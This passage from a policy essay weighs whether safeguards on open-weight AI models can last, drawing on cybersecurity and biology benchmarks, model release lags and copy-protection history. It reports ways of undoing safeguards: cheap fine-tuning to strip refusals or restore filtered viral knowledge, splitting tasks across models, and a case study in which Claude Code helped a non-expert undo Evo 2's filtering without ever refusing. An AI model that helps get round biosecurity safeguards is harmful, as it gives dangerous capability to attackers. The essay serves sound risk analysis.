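If scarce data turns out to be the main barrier, controlling the data would strengthen filtering. The protein study offers some support for this. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus, the models got worse mainly at those families, so training on the remaining families had not made up for the missing ones. An attacker would need the missing sequences. Restricting access to them would be a form of custody applied to data instead of weights, but it would come late for the viral proteins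 in this study, which anyone can already download.

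## Whether dangerous capability can be separated from useful capability

Most safeguards in open-weight models are still easy to undo. But even a permanent safeguard would fail the second of the four tests if it also removed the abilities people want the model for.

Denatured uranium could still be useful as reactor fuel because reactor fuel and explosives need partly different physical properties. The equivalent in an AI model would be something that only dangerous tasks depend on.

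### Knowledge, skill and willingness

To help someone with a dangerous task, a model needs the relevant facts, the skill to apply them and a tendency to comply instead of refusing. A developer only has to take away one of these, so it can pick whichever is easiest to remove without damaging the rest.

Specialised facts are the best candidate for separation. They come from a fairly small set of documents and few other tasks depend on them, so a developer can remove those documents from the training data with little loss of useful capability.

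General skills are much harder to remove. A model learns to debug a program or plan a long project from millions of ordinary examples, so a developer can't remove these skills by filtering out a small set of documents. The model also uses the same skills whether a project is harmful or not, so removing them would make it worse at harmless projects too.

A model's willingness to help with weapons is easy to separate from its usefulness, since a model that refuses questions about weapons can be excellent at everything else. But if the model's weights are open, a little fine-tuning removes the refusals.

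Some abilities fall between these groups. Writing an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a computer) requires both general programming skill and techniques that people usually learn through practice. A developer might be able to leave that practice out of a model's training. Anthropic has tried this, and its results are the best public evidence on whether a capability-limited release can work.

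### Models with less training in hacking

When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities during training. The company wanted to test new safeguards on this weaker model before releasing a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview to the public.

Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of the training for Opus 4.8 (May) and Opus 5 (July). *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks because it was more capable in general. Anthropic found that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but stayed well behind at exploiting them.

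The table compares the models with their safeguards turned off. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and those for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview from its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. In the open-source test, a model gets about 830 starting points in real software, with no hints, and has to find a flaw and exploit it. In the Firefox test, it gets known crashes and has to produce a working exploit, without some of the browser's outer defences. In the Chrome test, it gets credit for each of 16 steps towards an exploit. The last column shows Opus 5's result divided by that of Mythos 5.

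| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 relative to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: targets where the model found a flaw | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% | 99% |
| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a complete exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% | 59% |
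| Chrome: average steps completed, out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 94% |
| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | – | 24.4% | 33.7% | – | 47.0% | 72% |

It is hard to tell what Anthropic's efforts on Opus 4.7 achieved, because the announcement gives no scores for the same model trained without them. On a separate test of reproducing known flaws, the filters around the models cut Opus 4.7's success rate from 73.1% to 7.1% and Opus 4.8's from 78.8% to 1.0%. But such filters would not protect a model with open weights.

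Leaving out the cybersecurity tasks did almost nothing to limit Opus 5's ability to find flaws, which is unsurprising because a programmer who understands code well enough to fix it can usually see where it breaks. It did more to limit Opus 5's ability to develop exploits. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 of 250 for Mythos 5. The open-source test produced too few complete exploits to prove much.

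General weakness alone doesn't explain this gap, because Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5, the public version of the model behind Mythos 5, on several tests of programming and office work. Opus 5 may lack some specialised skill. But it is also half the price of Fable 5, and the two could differ in many ways besides cybersecurity training. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the gap the missing training explains.

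The gap also depends on the task. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that on another exploit test, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. On the Chrome test, Opus 5 completed nearly as many steps on average as the larger Mythos 5, but it produced 99 complete exploits while Mythos 5 produced 132.

Test results from the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic includes in the system card, are less encouraging about separating dangerous capability from useful capability. The institute gave an early version of Opus 5 a simulated company network to attack from the inside. The model completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models "similarly capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once they have access.

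These simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who knows what a good system administrator knows can get far into them without writing a new exploit. So the skill Opus 5 seems to lack matters less against the easiest targets, which include many schools and hospitals.

Evidence from other models suggests that cybersecurity skill comes mainly from general ability. Anthropic did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for cybersecurity either, and attributes whatever skill it has to general capability. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on the Chrome test where Opus 5 produced 99. Neither model was trained specifically for cybersecurity, so the difference probably came from everything else they had learned.

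Specialised training may still improve cybersecurity skills beyond what general ability provides. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber specifically to be better at security research, which would make little sense if general ability were enough.

The weaker of two models released in the same year can still be dangerous. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely without better safeguards. By July, Opus 5 had found flaws in slightly more targets than Mythos Preview and completed slightly more steps on the Chrome test, though it still produced fewer complete exploits in Firefox. Withholding the practice had delayed some of the dangerous skill by more than three months but hardly delayed the rest.

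Anthropic keeps Opus 5's weights private, so it can use filters to separate safe uses from dangerous ones more precisely. The public version is allowed to search source code for flaws, which helps programmers protect their own software. The filters block requests to write exploits or to find flaws in compiled programs, where the attacker often has no source code. Anthropic expected them to trigger about 85% less often than the stricter classifiers on Fable 5. If a developer published the weights of a similar model, only the limits of the model's own skill would restrict what people could do with it.

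How quickly someone could train the missing skill into the weights would also matter. A model that can already complete most of the steps towards an exploit might need little training to learn the rest. No outsider has been able to try this with Opus 5.

### Viruses left out of biology models

In biology, developers have withheld data instead of practice, and they have published the weights, so outsiders have been able to test the results.

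The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA, on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The developers of ESM3-open, an open-weight protein model, removed sequences from viruses and from the agents and toxins that the US government lists as dangerous.

The exclusion had the intended effect on Evo 2 as released. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements and found no correlation for proteins from viruses that infect humans. For human and bacterial proteins, Evo 2 was competitive with the best protein models of its type. On this evidence, Evo 2 passes the second test well, because the developers removed one group of viruses and the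 model remained useful for the rest of life.

How much excluding the data hindered legitimate work depends on which viruses a scientist studies. It probably did not hinder a project to design bacteriophages, which might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* update of March 2026 reports that 16 of the 285 designs tested worked, and none harmed unrelated strains of bacteria.

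Many other virologists also have little need for human viruses. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model for studying viral diversity in which only 0.2% of the training viruses infect humans and only 1% infect mammals. Its developers cite these small shares as one reason to consider the model low-risk. But a laboratory that wants to anticipate how a human virus will mutate, so that it can update a vaccine, needs the human virus data that was filtered out of Evo 2's training set. The filter also removed the crop viruses that a plant scientist might need.

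Such a scientist can add the missing data by fine-tuning, and so can anyone else. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the excluded ability they could restore to the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

The researchers first trained the model on some members of a virus group and tested it on a relative they had held back. When that relative was another species of the same genus, the model learned to predict its DNA about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. This took 50 training steps and 0.72 hours on one H100 chip, or about $3 at $4 an hour.

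Transfer between more distant relatives was much weaker. When the researchers held back a whole genus, 1,000 steps reduced the model's error measure by only about a fifth in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. Leaving out one dangerous species is therefore nearly useless if its close relatives remain. Leaving out a larger taxonomic group keeps the model's performance on those viruses poor until someone supplies the missing sequences, usually from a public database.

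Wei and colleagues also tried to restore the model's predictions about mutations. The table gives the correlation between those predictions and laboratory measurements.

| Model | Average correlation on human-virus proteins |
|---|---|
| Evo 2 as released | 0.034 |
| Evo 2 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning | 0.164 |
| Evo 2 as released, with a simple statistical readout of its activations | 0.159 |

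The fine-tuning took 28.9 chip-hours, or about $116, and brought Evo 2 close to ESM 2, an older protein model whose training data included viruses. The last row is more surprising because the researchers changed none of the weights. They fitted the readout to measurements of several thousand mutations, and it did about as well as the fine-tuned model. The data selection for this row differed slightly from that for the other two.

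Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had picked up relevant knowledge despite the filter. That seems right, but much of the score may not come from that knowledge. Evo 2 scored only 53% higher than a Llama language model tested with the same readout, even though Llama had not trained on DNA sequences as Evo 2 had. So roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score may reflect what the readout learned from the measurements. The remaining third could come from general rules about genes and proteins that also apply to viruses.

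All these correlations are low. Wei and colleagues consider the recovered ability limited and "not readily exploitable" for harm. Filtering also had little ability to remove, since even the unfiltered comparison model was poor at this task. A future model that performs much better on viral tasks would be a harder test of filtering. The Arc Institute similarly says that more capable models will need further safety work.

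### Rebuilding what was left out

Evo 2 can't look anything up, whereas a large language model can read documents, run programs and reason through many steps. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well when given the relevant text. A more capable model might be able to find that text itself, or do well without it.

Anthropic gives a harmless example of a model rebuilding an ability that testers had withheld. Opus 5 had to turn a drawing of a machine part into a three-dimensional computer model, but the testers gave it no way to view the drawing. Using general programming skill and knowledge of images, it wrote an image-analysis program, extracted the shapes from the raw pixels and reconstructed the part. It did this repeatedly, and no competing model managed it in five attempts.

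A model that reasons well may be able to rederive some of the knowledge that filtering removes, such as a mathematical proof, but it can't work out facts that somebody had to measure, such as a table of melting points. Much of biology and chemistry consists of measured facts. Against a strong reasoner, filtering should therefore work best where success depends on such measurements, and worst where a missing step follows from principles that the model still knows.

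The biology models give some support to this. Specific sequences were hard to infer, as Evo 2 could fill in a missing species from its close relatives but not a missing genus from more distant ones. General rules about how proteins tolerate change did carry over. In the protein-model study by Maiwald and colleagues, fine-tuning on mutation data from non-viral proteins recovered much of the lost ability to predict mutations in viral ones.

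Language models may be able to fill gaps in their training data. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that these models have a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from pieces scattered through the data. No theory predicts which abilities a given set of documents will produce, so a developer has to train the model and test it.

Most filtering experiments used models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which reason poorly by current standards. These experiments show that filtering removes facts, but they can't show how well a stronger model would fill the gaps. A model that can do a day's research by itself might not be held back for long by lacking those facts at the start.

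### Safe models that are unsafe together

Developers usually test one model at a time, but users can combine several. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports a small case study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. A person with no expertise in biology used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to fine-tune Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuning effectively removed the protection that filtering had provided. The work took a weekend, and Claude Code never refused.

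Each part of this combination had a reasonable safety case. Evo 2 contained little information about human viruses. Claude Code had safeguards against helping with biological weapons, but fine-tuning a published model on public data looks like ordinary scientific programming, and usually is. The sequences were in a public database for good reasons. Claude Code made up for the person's lack of skill, and fine-tuning on the sequences added the information missing from Evo 2.

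The case study shows how easily someone could undo the filter, but not whether they could do harm with the restored model, which had only the modest abilities that Wei and colleagues measured. There is little research on the next step, how well language models can operate specialised biology tools. RAND, an American research organisation, tested seven leading models on choosing suitable tools and examined in more detail how they worked with two of the tools, including ESM3. It describes such assessments as limited so far.

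People can also split a task between language models. A strong model that refuses harmful requests will still help with parts that look harmless, and a weaker model without refusals can handle the rest. This doesn't require any change to the strong model's weights. The strong model's developer can't prevent this by removing more knowledge from it, because the weaker model does the harmful part.

Hafstad's cap on a country's total uranium holdings addressed a similar problem, since several acceptable shipments could add up to an unacceptable amount. The cap worked only if someone tracked the total. A company that hosts its own model can look for suspicious patterns across one customer's requests, but it can't see what the same person asks a rival's model or a model running on their own computer.

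### Where separation looks feasible

Separation is most likely to work for narrow scientific subjects that depend on measurements and that few people write about. Developers can remove most of what a small language model knows about such a subject with little damage to the rest of its knowledge. This mainly affects specialists, such as vaccine researchers, who could use a separate model under trusted access. For biological sequence models, separation works about as well at release, but people can easily reverse it using public databases.

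Separation looks much less promising in cybersecurity. Finding flaws in software seems to be part of being good at programming, and defenders need that skill as much as attackers do. The ability to write exploits may be partly separable, and removing it from public models could help if it gave defenders a few months to fix the flaws those models find. It would do little to protect a badly run network that an attacker can enter without a new exploit.

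Persuasion, planning and the ability to run long projects are probably even harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts, because almost every useful task uses them. The same help with organisation that a hospital manager needs could also help someone with harmful plans.

A fairly cheap experiment would settle part of the question about cybersecurity. A developer could make two copies of one pretrained model and give both the same later training, except that only one would practise cybersecurity tasks. The developer would pay for pretraining only once. Comparing the copies on ordinary programming, finding security flaws, writing exploits and attacking simulated networks would show how much the missing practice holds a model back. An outside team could then try to train the missing skill into the restricted copy and record the cost.

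For biology, the most useful experiment would test a model that reasons well on a harmless, obscure field that its developer had filtered out of the training data. The model could search neighbouring fields and use software tools, but not read anything on the missing subject. Researchers would ask it some questions whose answers follow from general principles and others whose answers depend on measurements. If it did as well on both kinds as the same model trained without filtering, filtering would show little promise as a denaturant. If it did as well only on the questions it could reason out, developers would know that the subjects worth filtering are those that depend on measurements.

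## How soon others supply the capability that was withheld

Anthropic left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. The next month the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and two weeks later anyone could download the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

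The third of the four tests is whether anyone else supplies a version without the safeguard. The 1946 plan ruled this out by giving the Atomic Development Authority the uranium mines and the plants that could make undenatured fuel.

### Nothing like the Authority's mines

Casper and colleagues list the inputs to a model as talent, data, computing power and infrastructure. An AI version of the Authority would have to control at least one input that every rival needs.

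Chips come closest to fissile material in being hard for others to supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the chips and data for a competitive frontier model.

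The chip shortage may be one reason Chinese models trail at all, but it hasn't stopped them from competing. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* raises the question of how such a small model can match the leading public American ones.

The Authority would also have been a single owner with a single policy. Most of the chips are in the United States, but American companies compete, and some publish their models' weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025 and Amazon did with Ergo in December 2026. Once a company publishes a model, other people need only enough hardware to run it. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for that model at 217 gigabytes of memory, which is more than a laptop has but far less than a training cluster has. Uranium can't spread this way, because every bomb needs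 its own supply.

Access to training data is even harder to restrict than access to a mine, because much of the data is on the public web. A developer can also build its own environments for models to practice hacking, and rivals can obtain some of the rest through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Text on a weapons subject may be easier to withhold if it is scarce.

Expertise probably takes the longest to acquire. According to Interconnects, the simplest explanation for the model's success is that Z.ai, which has developed the GLM line since 2021, is very good at its work. But many companies employ people with this expertise, and nobody can lease out expertise and later take it back. So language models have no equivalent of the Authority. A shortage of chips or expertise can still slow a rival, so the length of the delay matters.

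### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's score and counting the time between the two. The result depends on when the count stops. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

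The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and lists its findings by date in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can handle. For cybersecurity, the main estimates are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI.

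| Ability | Lag | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, average | 3 months | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Overall, average | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Overall, best open model | 3 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Overall, best American open model | 6 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
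| Cybersecurity | 6–10 months | most of 2025 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |

AISI's range for July comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks it matched one from almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The October figure appears to be measured back from October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became public, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

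These estimates could be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. On the other hand, AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

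Figures for biology are harder to find, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other abilities. But every estimate in the table is under a year, whereas the 1946 committee expected the American atomic monopoly to last between five and twenty years.

### One release is enough

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one that lacks safeguards. If nine developers safeguard their models and a tenth releases an equally capable model without safeguards, that person will download the tenth model, and the other nine developers' safeguards will not prevent the misuse.

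The risk of an unsafeguarded release grows with the number of capable developers. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of publishing an unsafeguarded model this year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but a careless release can still happen when the industry as a whole is fairly careful. Özcan and colleagues pointed out that developers also don't share a standard for what counts as careless.

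Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Its lead was unusually large, about seven months on the trend line in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 143 days after the announcement.

Anthropic's researchers then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Vonk (2026) reports the capability results in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder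 set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 scored zero. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in portraying open rivals as dangerous. But Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, also show a large jump on a test of exploit writing, from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. The best closed models still scored higher.

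In June, Uren (2026) had already argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting one closed model no longer made much difference. That claim was about two months premature, given that GLM-5.2 scored zero on the harder tasks. The head start was also useful, because Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during it.

Z.ai released the model in stages and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies in the same article that, unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week. Whether the release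 helps defenders or attackers more, it largely ended the protection that Anthropic's restriction had provided, and Anthropic had no say in the decision.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

A developer can at least find out how much its own release would add, as OpenAI did in August 2025 before publishing the gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that testing the released version is not enough, because determined attackers will change it. So they fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

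OpenAI's researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train an equally good model from scratch. Further training brought the model's refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. The researchers then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another on hacking challenges from competitions. OpenAI has not released either version.

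The comparison included three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba, and OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get out of it with jailbreaks.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, but often by a small margin. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so with expensive fine-tuning, an open model nearly caught up with it on these tests in four months.

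Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking very little. The model still performed worse than o3, and every model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which extra hacking practice did not fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results. OpenAI assessed whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It released the model after its safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High and after finding that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests.

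This is a much better test than counting refusals, and other developers should copy it, but it leaves gaps. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made it more dangerous, and they did not try that. They also used small datasets and simple tools, and a better-equipped attacker a year later might get more out of the same weights.

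### Marginal risk and its ratchet

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the measure that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for judging open models. The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because if an equally dangerous model is already free to download, withholding another one mostly deprives legitimate users. But marginal risk depends on what the developer counts as already available. GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but no better than Mythos Preview. A closed model should count as available only to the extent that attackers can get its help, and simple jailbreaks failed against Claude, which suggests that many attackers could not.

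The reasoning also allows small increases in danger to add up. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises danger by less than five points on some scale. Ten releases that each add four points would all be allowed, and together they would add forty. Open models' hacking ability has risen release by release, though not always in small steps. GLM-5.2 led in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Kimi K3 outperformed it, and by the end of August GLM-5.3 had set a higher baseline for later releases.

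Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk. A fixed ceiling such as High doesn't move when a rival publishes something, so a series of small steps eventually reaches it. A developer could also keep the marginal method but compare each new model with those available on a fixed earlier date, so that small increases add up.

Once another developer has released a model above the capability ceiling, a developer that still observes the ceiling gives up the benefits of openness and prevents little harm. This objection is strong if the withheld model would be an exact duplicate, but a model with the same score can still widen access by being cheaper or easier to use. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable. Wallace and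 colleagues concede that their test scores don't measure these differences.

### What a head start is worth

A safeguard in open weights stops protecting anyone when somebody undoes it or when an equally capable model without it appears, whichever happens first:

protection gained = the smaller of (time to undo the safeguard) and (time until an unsafeguarded equal arrives)

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, and an unsafeguarded open model reaches the same level six months later, in July. If a careful developer releases a safeguarded open model with that ability in March, the safeguard can make a difference for at most four months.

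| Time needed to undo the safeguard | Protection gained |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 months | 2 months |
| 1 year | 4 months |
| 3 years | 4 months |

If the careful developer waited until July, the safeguard would gain nothing, however strong it was. Most current safeguards are in the first row, where they fail so quickly that the lag hardly matters. Better ones would soon be limited by the lag. The scientists of 1946 hoped denaturing would hold for one to three years, but a safeguard that durable would add nothing after the fourth month unless other developers used it too.

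Each additional developer that adds a durable safeguard can lengthen the time before others supply the withheld capability, but only until the next developer without one catches up. In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. If Kimi had had a durable safeguard and Ergo had not, the lag of unsafeguarded models would have grown by at most 84 days.

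In cybersecurity, a head start protects only those who install the fixes before it ends. Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

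## What software copy protection shows about locks in the user's hands

Many game publishers also pay to put a digital lock on a new game, knowing that somebody will eventually break it, because even a delay protects the early weeks of sales, which matter most. Film, music and software companies were giving the public locked files long before anyone published the weights of a language model. Their record is the closest software precedent for a safeguard that has to work on somebody else's computer.

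### The key comes with the lock

Digital rights management (DRM) limits what people can do with a file after they receive it. A film company might encrypt a film and attach a rule that it plays on only one device. Encryption normally keeps a message from outsiders who don't have the key. With DRM, the company wants to stop the customer from copying the film, but the customer's player needs the key to show it. The company can hide the key inside the player, but it still has to give the customer the player with the key in it.

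Four Microsoft employees explained in 2002 why this matters so much for anything sold to the public. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing services to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

1. Some users of any widely distributed item will have it in a form they can copy.
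2. Users will copy things if they can and if they find them interesting.
3. Fast connections link the users to each other.

The first assumption allows for experts who break the lock and for copies that leak before the company applies it. Once one unlocked copy circulates, other people can download it without any skill, however strong the lock is.

A leak therefore becomes more likely as the number of copies grows. Suppose one holder in a million is able and willing to release an unlocked copy. If a company gives out 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. With ten million copies, the chance is over 99.99%.

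Biddle and colleagues called a lock "break once, break everywhere" if learning to break one player lets people break all the others. Making each player different can avoid this weakness, but one broken player still exposes everything it can play. By 2002, people had broken every deployed software copy-protection system.

The paper limits its argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and leaves out military and industrial secrets. It also states that the argument depends on how quickly copies spread. If people shared only within isolated groups of friends, even a weak lock would be highly effective.

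### No general way to hide a program

Companies have also tried obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand it. A perfect obfuscator would turn any program into a "virtual black box". The person running it could learn no more than by sending inputs to a copy on someone else's server and reading the outputs.

In a result first presented in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no such general obfuscator can exist. A simplified version of the proof uses a program P that contains two long random numbers, a and b, and a secret, s:

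P(x) = b, if x is the number a

P(x) = s, if x is a program that gives b when its input is a

P(x) = 0, for anything else

Someone who can only send inputs to P would have to guess a, which is practically impossible, so they would see only zeros. Someone who holds P can use P as its own input. P gives b when its input is a, so it meets the second condition and the output is s. An obfuscated version of P has to give the same outputs as P, so running that version on itself also gives s. The full proof is more elaborate because it also covers programs that are too long to serve as their own input.

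The impossibility extends to obfuscators that only approximately preserve what a program does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it also extends to programs made of a few layers of simple threshold units, a design that resembles a neural network. But Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. It may still be possible to hide some useful programs.

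Cryptographers have since worked on a weaker goal, obfuscating two programs that do the same thing so that nobody can tell the results apart. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained reported in June 2026 that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin considers a secure and usable version still out of reach.

If a developer could obfuscate a language model perfectly, they could bundle it with filters that no user could remove, and nobody could fine-tune its weights. That would be close to a denaturant. But jailbreaks and distillation could still work, and nobody would be watching for them.

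Barak's essay on the theorem describes what happens when designers can't define what their protection guarantees. Someone builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, a hacker breaks it, and the designers adjust it and try again. Barak calls this "fuzzy security" and argues that ordinary testing doesn't help much, because attackers look for the cases that testers never thought of. Tamper-resistant safeguards for AI models have followed much the same cycle so far.

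### Films, music and consoles

DVDs went on sale in 1996 with encrypted films. In 1999 a program called DeCSS, which removed the encryption, appeared online, and people spread its code through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. DVDs still sold far better than the film industry had expected. A film company can do well if most customers find it easier to buy or rent a disc than to look for a copy, but a safeguard against biological weapons can fail even if most people never try to get around it.

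The Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, planned to put inaudible watermarks in songs so that players could refuse unauthorised copies. In September 2000 it invited the public to try to remove its proposed watermarks within about three weeks. A team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University reported defeating all four, though the initiative disputed this. The initiative went dormant the next year. Biddle and colleagues doubted that such schemes could ever work, because every player would need a detector and the detectors would typically share one secret key, so once that key leaked, the players customers already owned would no longer protect anything.

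The designers of Blu-ray, which went on sale in 2006, planned for leaks by making the keys replaceable. By early 2007, people had published keys that opened the discs then in shops. The body that managed the keys replaced them for later discs, but someone had broken the replacement by the time the first of those discs went on sale. New keys also couldn't protect discs already sold. Developers of open-weight models likewise can't add protection to copies people have already downloaded.

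Copy protection has worked better on game consoles. Hackers broke the protection on Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, within a year. Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, took them about four years, and Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, went more than ten years without a hack that let owners play pirated games. A console maker designs the chip, writes the operating system, runs the online store and can ban a modified machine from online play. A developer that publishes a model's weights has none of these advantages.

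### What a few weeks are worth

Denuvo, an Austrian company, has sold protection for PC games since 2014. Its software is built into each game's code and requires the player to activate the game online. Denuvo has admitted that every protected game eventually gets cracked, but how long this takes varies greatly.

| Game | When crackers broke it | How long the protection lasted |
|---|---|---|
| *FIFA 18* | 2017 | Less than a day |
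| *Assassin's Creed Origins* | 2018 | About three months |
| *Hitman 2* | 2018 | Broken three days before the official release |
| *Mafia: The Old Country* | 2026 | Almost a year |
| *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* | 2026 | Broken at launch |

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, used this variation to estimate how much revenue the delay protects. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that he studied 86 games sold on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between 2014 and 2022. A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, while a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. TweakTown quotes Volckmann as relying on "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", because the comparison would be misleading if crackers chose games that were going to sell badly anyway.

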